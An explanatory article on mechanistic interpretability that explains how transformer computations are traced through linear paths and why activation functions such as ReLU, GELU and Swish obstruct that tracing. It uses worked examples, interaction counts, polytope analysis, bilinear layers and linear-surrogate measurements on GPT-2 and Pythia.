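# Elementwise nonlinearities and the tracing of computation in transformers

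## How a computation is traced through the linear parts of a transformer

An elementwise nonlinearity is a fixed function of one number, such as max(0, x), that a neural network applies separately to each of its hidden units. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, have one in every MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, the feed-forward part of the network. Without such a function, a deep network is only a linear classifier (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*), because a chain of linear maps is itself a linear map.

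Elementwise nonlinearities make it harder to work out how a network arrives at its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a trained network's computations, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Where the network is linear, they can multiply its weight matrices together to find how much each input contributes to each output. They cannot continue this multiplication through an activation function, the usual name for an elementwise nonlinearity inside a layer.

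### The residual stream, attention heads and the MLP

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector at each position into logits.

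Every layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, which is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another, so two layers can communicate even when many others lie between them. If an early layer writes through $W_O$ and a later one reads through $W_I$, the product $W_I W_O$ describes their direct connection.

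Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel, and a head computes its output at position $i$ in three steps:

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O r_i$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head also computes these shares from the stream, by scoring each pair of positions with $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$ and applying a softmax, which makes the scores positive and sum to 1. With the shares fixed, the rest of the computation is linear, and the three steps combine into $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$, where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The head gathers information from positions according to the attention pattern $A$ and transforms it with $W_{OV}$.

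An MLP layer works on one position at a time. An up-projection maps the stream to a wider set of hidden units (neurons), typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron, and a down-projection maps the result back:

$$m(x) = W_{\text{down}}\, \sigma(W_{\text{up}}\, x)$$

### Activation functions and gated layers

The simplest common choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. Its graph is flat at zero for negative inputs and a line of slope 1 for positive ones, with a corner at the origin.

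Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a smoother variant of ReLU, $\text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1 depending on the input's sign, while GELU multiplies it by a fraction that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the input increases. The two graphs nearly coincide far from zero. GELU's graph is rounded near zero, where ReLU's has a corner, and dips slightly below the axis on the negative side. No part of it is exactly straight.

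Swish came out of an automated search through candidate formulas, which Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) describe in *Searching for Activation Functions*. It is $\text{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, with $\text{sigmoid}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $\beta = 0$ it is the straight line $x/2$, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches ReLU. At the usual setting, $\beta = 1$, its dip is deeper than GELU's: *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) gives a minimum of about −0.278. A few values show how close the three functions are, and where they part:

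| x | ReLU | GELU | Swish (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

Most recent models use a more elaborate layer, the gated linear unit or GLU, which has two up-projections and multiplies their results together. In the notation of Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*,

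$$\text{GLU}(x) = P\big((Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $P$ is the down-projection. The original version used a sigmoid for $\sigma$, and with Swish in its place the layer is a SwiGLU. (A bilinear layer leaves $\sigma$ out altogether.)

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared these layers at equal size, cutting the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to offset the parameters added by the third matrix. After 524,288 training steps, the SwiGLU model reached a log-perplexity of 1.636 on held-out text, against 1.677 for ReLU (lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation for the result, attributing it to "divine benevolence". SwiGLU has since become standard in open models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Tracing a computation through these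 models therefore requires handling a gate as well as an activation function.

### Features, circuits and two ways to explain a network

A trace usually connects features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. For example, one feature might be "this text is in French". A contributor to the forum discussion *What is a circuit?* notes that early papers used "feature" for both the property and its internal representation, and that researchers now tend to call the representation a latent.

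Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which would prevent a reader from studying features one neuron at a time. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) describes this idea, called superposition, and uses it to explain one reason activation functions are useful. If three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and only the first is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero. This works as long as few features are active at once.

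A circuit is a set of features or weights, with their connections, that together perform an identifiable computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) made circuits a research programme, claiming that they are meaningful and recur across models. They worked mostly on image networks, studying the connections between neurons.

Superposition makes that harder, and much recent work starts from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct another network's activation vectors, each as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Many of the dictionary's entries have a recognisable meaning. This is activation-based analysis because it explains a network from the internal values it produces on a sample of inputs. Weight-based analysis uses only the parameters, so it doesn't require running the network on data.

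Pearce and colleagues object that a dictionary only lists which features are present, without explaining how the network formed them or what effect they have later in the network. Other researchers have estimated those links with gradients and linear approximations, but Pearce and colleagues think such estimates have weak guarantees for inputs outside the sample. An explanation derived from the weights would avoid this problem, if it can be extracted.

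### Expanding a transformer into paths

Researchers can trace a computation through one simplified kind of transformer, which Elhage and colleagues studied. It has attention layers but no MLPs. They also set aside biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling of the residual stream before each layer).

The smallest case has no layers at all. Its logits are $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token, so the best it can do is to learn which tokens tend to follow which. With one attention layer, the stream at position $i$ holds the embedding of the current token plus the outputs of the heads. Multiplying out gives

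$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

where $t_j$ is a vector with a 1 for the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Every term is a path from an input token to the output. The first runs straight down the residual stream, and each of the others passes through one head.

The attention shares $A^h_{ij}$ depend on the input, so the formula as a whole is not linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice, recording the attention patterns in the first run and forcing the model to use them in the second. With the patterns frozen, the logits are an exact linear function of the tokens.

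A model with two tokens, a and b, two dimensions and one head is small enough to work by hand. Let

$$W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column of $W_E$ is the embedding of a, the second that of b. Working from right to left along the path through the head, $W_V W_E$ is the identity matrix, multiplying by $W_O$ gives $W_O$ itself, and multiplying by $W_U$ gives

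$$W_U W_O W_V W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column stands for a token that the head can attend to, and each row for a token's logit. If the head attends fully to an a, it raises the logit of a by 2 and lowers the logit of b by 2. If it attends fully to a b, it raises the logit of b by 1. We can tell from these four numbers, without running any text through the model, that the head makes a token it has attended to more likely to occur again.

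In this example, the model receives the text "a b", and at the second position the head puts 0.75 of its attention on a and 0.25 on b. The direct path is $W_U W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, whose second column corresponds to the current token, b.

| Path | Logit of a | Logit of b |
|---|---|---|
| Current token b, direct | 1 | 0 |
| Token a, through the head | 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 | 0.75 × (−2) = −1.5 |
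| Token b, through the head | 0.25 × 0 = 0 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| Sum | 2.5 | −1.25 |

Running the model layer by layer gives the same logits, 2.5 and −1.25. The entries in the table are exact and account for all of the output.

In real one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues read the large entries of these matrices as patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A and the current token B raise the probability that C comes next. Most heads used much of their capacity for copying. The expansion also exposed mistakes that the models make. A head's attention to A depends on both A and B, but what it then adds to the logits depends only on A. So a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

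The result is exact but very large. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one expanded matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of such a model to understanding a giant linear regression, because the algorithm is fully understood but there is far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

### Induction heads

A second attention layer adds paths that run through two heads in turn. Such a path has the attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and the matrix $W_U W^{h_2}_{OV} W^{h_1}_{OV} W_E$. With 12 heads in each layer, there are 144 of these paths, along with 24 paths through a single head and one direct path. When Elhage and colleagues removed the two-head paths from a small two-layer model, the loss hardly changed.

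Freezing the attention patterns leaves out how a second-layer head computes its attention scores. Those scores also depend on the residual stream, so the same expansion applies to them before the softmax. This expansion led Elhage and colleagues to induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. If the text contains "A B" and later another A, an induction head raises the predicted probability of B.

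1. At the position of B, a first-layer head attends one position back and adds information about A to the stream.
2. At the later A, a second-layer head compares its current token with what that first head wrote at each earlier position. The match is at B, so it attends there.
3. The head's $W_{OV}$ matrix copies what it finds, and the logit of B goes up.

Evidence from both the weights and the model's behaviour supports this account. The matrix that does the matching in step 2 and the one that does the copying in step 3 both had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, as expected if a matrix maps tokens back to themselves. Elhage and colleagues note that this isn't proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it should copy. The heads also attended to the right places when the model was given a repeating sequence of random tokens, where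 knowledge of ordinary text couldn't help.

A bug in the authors' code hid some of the connections between heads in one of the paper's figures, which was later corrected. The corrected figure still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Where the trace stops

The analysis so far covers models without MLP layers, but these layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues call the omission a major weakness of their work. They attribute it partly to the neurons, which they found much harder to form hypotheses about than attention heads, and partly to the GELU activation function, which they could not linearise as they had attention.

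The expansion does get as far as the activation function from both sides. In a one-layer model with an MLP, the values that enter the activation function are

$$W_{\text{up}} W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_{\text{up}} W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

which is the earlier formula with $W_{\text{up}}$ in place of $W_U$. It gives the exact amount by which each token pushes each neuron up or down. On the far side, $W_U W_{\text{down}}$ gives the exact effect of each neuron on each logit. Between the two stands a function of a single number, the same one for every neuron, with a formula that fits on one line. What would the expansion need in order to pass through it?

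## Why an activation function breaks the trace

The expansion would need a rule for dividing an activation function's output among its input terms in order to pass through it. Linear maps have such a rule. Since $W(a+b) = Wa + Wb$, one can follow each path separately and add the results. ReLU has no equivalent rule. If one token raises a neuron's input by 3 and another lowers it by 2, the neuron outputs 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. The second token lowers the output by 2 when the first is present and has no effect when it is absent.

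Pearce and colleagues attribute the difficulty to higher-order interactions that elementwise nonlinearities introduce between a layer's inputs. Checking that claim requires an exact definition of an interaction.

### Interaction order

Suppose that each input is either present or absent, and write $f(T)$ for the output when only the inputs in the set $T$ are present. The interaction between inputs 1 and 2 is whatever their joint effect adds to their separate effects:

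$$I(\{1,2\}) = f(\{1,2\}) - f(\{1\}) - f(\{2\}) + f(\emptyset)$$

For three inputs, subtracting the three pairs removes each single input twice, so the singles have to go back in. Continuing this inclusion and exclusion for a set $S$ of any size gives

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T)$$

The interaction's order is $|S|$, the number of inputs in the set. Game theorists call $I(S)$ the Harsanyi dividend, and *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses it to study trained networks. Like a logical AND, $I(S)$ counts towards the output only when every member of $S$ is present. The output is exactly $f(\emptyset)$ plus the interactions of all the sets whose members are all present.

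Three inputs, each 0 or 1, are enough to separate ReLU from a polynomial:

| Inputs present | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) | (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Any one | 0 | 0 |
| Any two | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 4 |

For ReLU, the interaction of each pair is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, and the interaction of the triple is $2 - 3 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 0 - 0 = -1$. For the square, the interaction of each pair is $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2$, and the interaction of the triple is $4 - 3 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 0 - 1 = 0$.

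The triple interaction of −1 means that the interaction between any two inputs to the ReLU neuron depends on the third. When $x_1$ is absent, $x_2$ and $x_3$ together add 1 more than they do separately. When $x_1$ is present, they add the same amount together as separately. In the square, $x_2$ and $x_3$ together add 2 more than they do separately, whether or not $x_1$ is present. This is because each term in the expanded square is the product of one item from each of two brackets, so no term can contain three different inputs, however many inputs there are.

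ReLU, GELU and Swish aren't polynomials, so they have no degree to cap the order of interactions between inputs. In a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + \dots + x_n - 1)$, every set of two or more inputs has an interaction, which is +1 if the set has an even number of members and −1 if it has an odd number. With ten inputs, that makes 1,013 interactions, of every order from 2 to 10. The square of the same sum has only ten single effects and 45 pairwise interactions.

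A ReLU allows high-order interactions, but whether they occur depends on the weights and the inputs. If we change the −1 to −9, a ten-input neuron fires only when all its inputs are present, and its only interaction has order 10. If we change it to 0, the neuron never switches off and has no interactions.

### What happens when one input goes missing

Researchers often test what an input contributes by ablation, which means removing it and seeing how the output changes. When all the inputs to the three-input neuron are present, removing any one of them lowers the output from 2 to 1. Each input therefore seems to contribute 1, but these contributions add up to 3 and the output is only 2.

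With only $x_1$ and $x_2$ present, the neuron's output is 1, and removing $x_2$ would lower it to 0. If $x_1$ is removed first, the neuron is already off, so removing $x_2$ makes no difference. Removing $x_1$ alone therefore changes $x_2$'s contribution from 1 to 0.

Sharkey describes this with a "modifier vector" $m(x)$, defined so that

$$\sigma(Wx) = m(x) \odot Wx$$

For ReLU, each entry of $m(x)$ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If $m(x)$ had a simple expression in terms of the input features, the trace could continue. But the general way to get $m(x)$ is to run the layer and divide each neuron's output by its input, which relies on the same computation we are trying to explain.

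One can still freeze $m$, as Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns. A ReLU layer then becomes the matrix $W_{\text{down}}\, \text{diag}(m)\, W_{\text{up}}$, and the path expansion can be applied. The explanation is exact for the input that produced $m$ and for every other input that activates the same neurons. How many inputs it covers depends on how many on-off patterns there are.

### On-off patterns

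*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) treats these patterns geometrically. Each ReLU neuron divides the input space with a flat boundary and is active on one side and inactive on the other. Together, the boundaries cut the space into convex regions called polytopes. Within each polytope, the whole layer is a single affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. The paper labels each polytope with a spline code, a string of ones and zeros with one digit per neuron.

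A layer of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible codes, or 4,096 for 12 neurons, and each code can have its own matrix. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) gives the general upper bound on the number of codes as $k^N$ for $N$ neurons whose activation functions have $k$ straight pieces.

Not every code need occur. Three lines in a plane make at most seven regions, so three neurons that read a two-dimensional input can't produce all eight patterns. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the count for $m$ neurons with boundaries in general position in $d$ dimensions:

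$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{m}{i}$$

This number equals $2^m$ when the number of neurons $m$ is at most the number of input dimensions $d$, and is roughly $m^d/d!$ when $m$ is much larger than $d$. An MLP layer with 512 input dimensions and 2,048 neurons falls between these cases. For this layer, the formula gives a number of patterns with about 500 digits, compared with 617 digits for $2^{2048}$.

Hanin and Rolnick prove that in randomly initialised ReLU networks, the average number of regions has an upper bound that depends on the number of neurons and the input dimension but not on the number of layers. They also trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count began near half the square of the number of neurons (about 1,800 for 60 neurons), far below the exponential maximum, and changed little over 20 passes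 through the data. But the bound has the input dimension as its exponent, so a network with few regions in a two-dimensional slice could still have an enormous number across the hundreds of dimensions of a residual stream.

Crossing from one polytope to another can change what a direction means. In a linear network, doubling the activations in one layer only scales the logits. But when Black and colleagues scaled up an image classifier's activations for a picture of a cougar, without changing their direction, the classifier relabelled the picture as a cheetah. They expect neighbouring polytopes to have similar maps and hope that researchers can describe them in groups, but concede that polytopes are far harder to reason about than directions. For GELU and Swish, the polytope description is only approximate, because neither function is exactly linear over any interval.

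### Poor units in a fixed basis

Superposition makes it hard to describe an MLP neuron by neuron, even though each neuron is a simple function of a weighted sum. Black and colleagues show a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to words such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

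A neuron like this takes input from every feature whose direction overlaps with its own weights, which makes the $n$ in the counts above large. Its output also means little by itself. In an example from Black and colleagues, neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron can detect cars by firing only when A and B are both active. Its threshold makes the two inputs interact, and that interaction picks out the meaning they share. A description that lists the neurons one at a time leaves the interaction out.

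An elementwise function also prevents a researcher from switching to units that are easier to interpret. In a chain of linear maps, one can rotate the vector between two matrices and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing any output, so a researcher can rewrite the computation in terms of whichever directions have a clear meaning. With an elementwise function between the two matrices, the rotation can change the output. For example, ReLU turns the vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. An exact description of the hidden layer therefore has to use the neurons as its coordinates, even when they have no clear meaning.

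Researchers once saw an advantage in the activation function. Because it singles out the neurons, it encourages features to align with them, an idea known as the privileged basis hypothesis. Black and colleagues note that in many cases the features don't align with the neurons.

### Why a product behaves differently

A bilinear layer also performs a nonlinear operation on each hidden unit, but the operation is a multiplication, and multiplication distributes over addition. If a hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input, then

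$$(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = \sum_i \sum_j w_i v_j\, x_i x_j$$

Unlike with ReLU, the output of this unit is a sum of separate contributions from each pair of inputs, and the coefficient of each contribution is the product of two weights. The square in the worked example is a unit of this kind in which $w$ and $v$ are equal and the −1 is the weight on a constant input.

The formula still holds if $x$ is a sum of features instead of a list of separate inputs. For features $d_1, d_2, \dots$ with strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the unit outputs the sum of $a_i a_j (w \cdot d_i)(v \cdot d_j)$ over all pairs. Sharkey calls such a layer "additively pairwise nonlinear", in contrast to standard MLPs, where a feature's contribution can depend on all the others in a way that can't be written as a sum. In his notation, a bilinear layer's modifier vector is $W_1 x$, a linear function of the input that one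 can read from the weights.

Removing an input from a bilinear layer changes what the others contribute. In $x_1(x_2 + x_3)$, removing $x_1$ eliminates the effect of both $x_2$ and $x_3$. But the formula gives the size of the loss in advance, because the terms that contain $x_1$ disappear and the coefficients of all the others stay the same.

A bilinear layer can also be described without reference to its individual neurons. Its product acts unit by unit, so rotating the hidden vector would still change the result. But a weighted sum of quadratic expressions is itself quadratic, so one can combine all the hidden units that feed an output into a single matrix $Q$ for which the output is $x^T Q x$, and rewrite $Q$ in any basis for the input. A weighted sum of ReLU neurons doesn't generally reduce to a single neuron in this way. A SwiGLU layer also multiplies two factors, but it doesn't reduce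 to such a matrix because one of them has already passed through Swish.

### How many interactions trained networks use

The counts for ReLU are upper bounds. A group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has written more than 20 papers on interactions in trained networks and reports far lower numbers.

Ren and colleagues tested three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, on 1,000 sentences from a question-answering dataset. They selected ten words in each sentence and measured the model's output for all 1,024 combinations of masked words. They counted an interaction as salient if it was at least 5% as large as the largest one in the sentence. High-order interactions were usually close to zero. On average, they found 29 salient interactions per sentence in OPT, 51 in LLaMA and 30 in Aquila, whereas a single ReLU neuron with ten inputs can have 1,013 interactions.

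They also offer a proof that interactions will be few if there are none above some order $M$, if the model's average confidence rises as fewer words are masked, and if its confidence doesn't collapse on masked text. In the experiments $M$ was 9, which excludes only the one interaction among all ten words, so the first condition seems to assume little of the conclusion. The condition about rising confidence failed for 10 to 15% of sentences, and these had more interactions (66 on average in Aquila, against 30 for the rest). Ren and colleagues list cases where the result doesn't hold, including periodic functions, parity (whether the number of ones in a string is odd) and an OR over many inputs.

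The number of interactions needed to describe a function can depend heavily on which types are allowed. When every input is 0 or 1, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + \dots + x_n - 1)$ equals the sum of the inputs minus their OR, which is 1 if any input is 1. For ten inputs, allowing ORs reduces 1,013 AND interactions to 11 terms. Zhang's group now uses both ANDs and ORs. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) applies the combined method to image classifiers, a network for 3D shapes, and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 depending on the model, with no clear trend by size. The 100 largest interactions reproduced the outputs on all the masked versions of an input with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect match.

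Some of this sparsity comes from the method. With both ANDs and ORs there are about twice as many possible terms as outputs to match, so many sets of terms would fit, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest total size. The researchers also chose the ten words or phrases by hand. Still, a hundred numbers reproduce about a thousand outputs, and an arbitrary function couldn't be compressed that much.

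The theory is less settled than the measurements. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) reports about 45.6 salient interactions per image on a standard set of small photographs. It also acknowledges that it is hard to check whether a real network meets the conditions of the proof, and that the proof didn't cover AND and OR interactions together. Zhang and colleagues have since given a bound for the combined case, but it depends on how much positive and negative interactions cancel out, which they measured but did not derive.

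Researchers at UC Berkeley reached a similar conclusion using different terms, partly because Harsanyi interactions amplify noise. The formula for $I(S)$ adds and subtracts $2^{|S|}$ outputs, and Ren and colleagues themselves calculate that the variance of any noise in those outputs grows by that factor. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that an earlier algorithm based on these interactions failed in practice for that reason. SPEX instead uses a Fourier transform, which writes the output as a weighted sum of parities and doesn't amplify noise. It handles inputs of around 1,000 words, and most of the large terms it finds involve fewer than five words. In "Her acting never fails to impress", it finds the interaction between "never" and "fails", while methods that score words separately treat both as positive.

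Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that about 200 Fourier terms were enough to match the accuracy of their full fitted model on film reviews of 256 to 512 words. They also found that when a set of words had one of the strongest interactions, the same set with one word removed did too more than 80% of the time. The interactions are few but they matter, because explanations that only added up the effects of separate words stopped improving however many masked examples they received.

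The two groups' totals aren't directly comparable, because an AND of three inputs becomes eight Fourier terms. The highest order is the same in both vocabularies, so the groups' agreement that the order is low is the more reliable result.

Work on sensitivity suggests why training might favour low orders. A function is highly sensitive if changing one input often changes the output. Parity is the extreme case, because every change flips the answer, and it has AND interactions of every order. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), transformers learned less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older type of language network, when both fitted their training data almost perfectly. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that a transformer which computes a highly sensitive function must sit in a very steep minimum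 of the loss, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the loss. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers are biased towards low sensitivity, and finds in experiments that this bias persists after training. These results concern functions on strings of bits and may not apply to text.

### What few interactions leave unsolved

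Elementwise nonlinearities can introduce higher-order interactions, but this does not fully explain why trained networks are hard to trace. The networks in these studies have few strong high-order interactions and are still hard to trace.

Part of the reason is that the studies measure whole networks. Thousands of neurons could each have high-order interactions that largely cancel in the output. Zhang and colleagues describe the interactions they measure as a property of the entire network, not of particular neurons, and say that their explanation isn't fully equivalent to the function the network computes. The explanation also covers only masked versions of one input at a time. Butler and colleagues see finding which combinations of inputs matter as a step before asking how the model computes with them.

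Analysts also find the interactions by running the model. An exact count takes 1,024 runs for ten words, and each additional word doubles that number. Kang and colleagues' method needs roughly 20,000 runs for 100 inputs, and Butler and colleagues cut that by about a factor of ten. Even if a network depends on only 30 combinations of words, an analyst who has only its ReLU weights has no general shortcut for identifying them.

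However many bilinear layers are stacked, their output is a polynomial in the input. A single finite formula therefore holds for every input, and its coefficients can be computed from the weights by addition and multiplication. Low order can't be the main advantage of these layers, because two of them can already produce order 4 and each further layer can double the order again.

The three-input example shows the difference. On inputs of 0 or 1, the ReLU neuron also has an exact polynomial, made from the interactions computed earlier:

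$$x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - x_1x_2x_3$$

But it took a table of the neuron's outputs to find those coefficients, and they only hold at the values in the table. If all three inputs are at half strength, the polynomial gives 0.625 and the neuron outputs 0.5. The square expands to

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + 2x_1x_2 + 2x_1x_3 + 2x_2x_3 - 2x_1 - 2x_2 - 2x_3 + 1$$

with coefficients that come directly from the weights. At half strength both the expansion and the original expression give 0.25, and they agree at every other input as well.

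## Measuring how far a trained MLP is from linear or quadratic

An MLP layer in a working model receives only a small part of its possible inputs. If a linear or quadratic function closely approximates the layer's outputs on those inputs, a researcher can replace the layer with that function, called a surrogate, and continue the trace through it. The error of the best linear surrogate also measures how much the layer depends on its activation function.

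### Fitting a linear surrogate

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, applied the following procedure to six language models:

1. Run text through the model and record, at each position, the vector $x$ that enters the MLP and the vector $y$ that leaves it. Balogh used 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.
2. Find the matrix $W$ and the constant $b$ for which $Wx + b$ comes closest to $y$ in squared error.
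3. Put $Wx + b$ in place of the MLP, leave the rest of the model as it was, and measure the perplexity on fresh text.

Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Step 2 has an exact solution. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes ordinary least squares numerically fragile, so Balogh used ridge regression, which adds a small penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the recorded inputs and outputs with their averages subtracted, then

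$$W^T = (X^T X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^T Y, \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

and $b$ makes up the difference between the averages.

Training the linear map by gradient descent, instead of solving for it exactly, can make a layer look less linear than it is, because the optimisation can be slow. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, tried it on an early layer of GPT-2. After 3,000 steps the trained map explained about 25% of the variance in the layer's outputs (an $R^2$ of 0.25), while the exact solution explained 95%.

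The result also depends on what the surrogate replaces. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, 2024) compared the residual stream before and after whole transformer layers and found that a linear map predicted one from the other almost perfectly, with scores near 0.99. The scores were high largely because each layer adds a fairly small vector to the stream, and they fell clearly when the incoming stream was subtracted from the output. For the MLP alone, *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) had already found that linear maps left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained in BERT, an older language model.

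### The cost of replacing one layer

Balogh's six models come from the GPT-2 and Pythia families and range from 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The table gives the rise in perplexity from replacing a single MLP, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Cheapest layer tested | Costliest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Layer 8: +1.6% | Layer 23 (the last): +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | Layer 5: +0.38% | Layer 31: +3.7% |
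| Pythia-160M | Layer 5: +8.6% | Layer 2: +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | Layer 12: +3.1% | Layer 6: +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | Layer 6: +7.4% | Layer 2: +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Layer 10: +1.9% | Layer 0: +513.2% |

In GPT-2 Medium, the degradation was between 1.6 and 2.5% for each of layers 2 to 15. Two of the Pythia models in the table had no middle layers with degradation under 4% among the five or six layers tested in each, although Balogh writes that every model has such layers.

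Replacing an MLP with a linear approximation may do little harm because the MLP is nearly linear, or because it contributes so little at that point in the network that even a poor approximation is good enough. Deleting the MLP would help distinguish these explanations, but the table doesn't include that baseline.

Researchers don't yet know why linearising GPT-2 degrades it less than linearising Pythia does. Balogh suspects the architecture, because GPT-2 runs attention and then the MLP, whereas Pythia runs both in parallel on the same input, which may leave its MLPs to do more of the computation. Whipp compared GPT-2 with Pythia-160M, which has the same width, depth and activation function. A linear map explained 95% of the variance in layer 1 of GPT-2 but only 45% in layer 1 of Pythia, and Whipp concluded that linearity is "learned, not architectural". Both models use GELU, so GELU can't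 explain the difference. But they arrange attention and MLPs differently, so the comparison doesn't rule out Balogh's explanation.

Balogh's and Whipp's measurements of Pythia-160M are close at layer 2 but differ widely at layer 0. At layer 2, Balogh's 117.9% increase is about 53 points of perplexity, close to Whipp's 56. At layer 0, Balogh's figure is about 8 points and Whipp's is 52. This gap is hard to explain because both fitted their maps exactly and on Wikipedia text. Single figures of this kind therefore need some caution.

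### Which positions need the activation function

A model could also use the linear map at some positions and the full MLP at others. For each position, Balogh computed $\delta$, the loss with the linear map minus the loss with the MLP, then trained a gate to predict from $x$ whether $\delta$ was below its median. The smallest gate is a logistic regression with $d+1$ parameters (1,025 for GPT-2 Medium), one for each of the $d$ dimensions of $x$ plus a constant.

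In the GPT-2 models, gates sent between 25 and 56% of positions through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Larger gates gave no consistent improvement. At four of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium, perplexity fell, by at most 0.10%.

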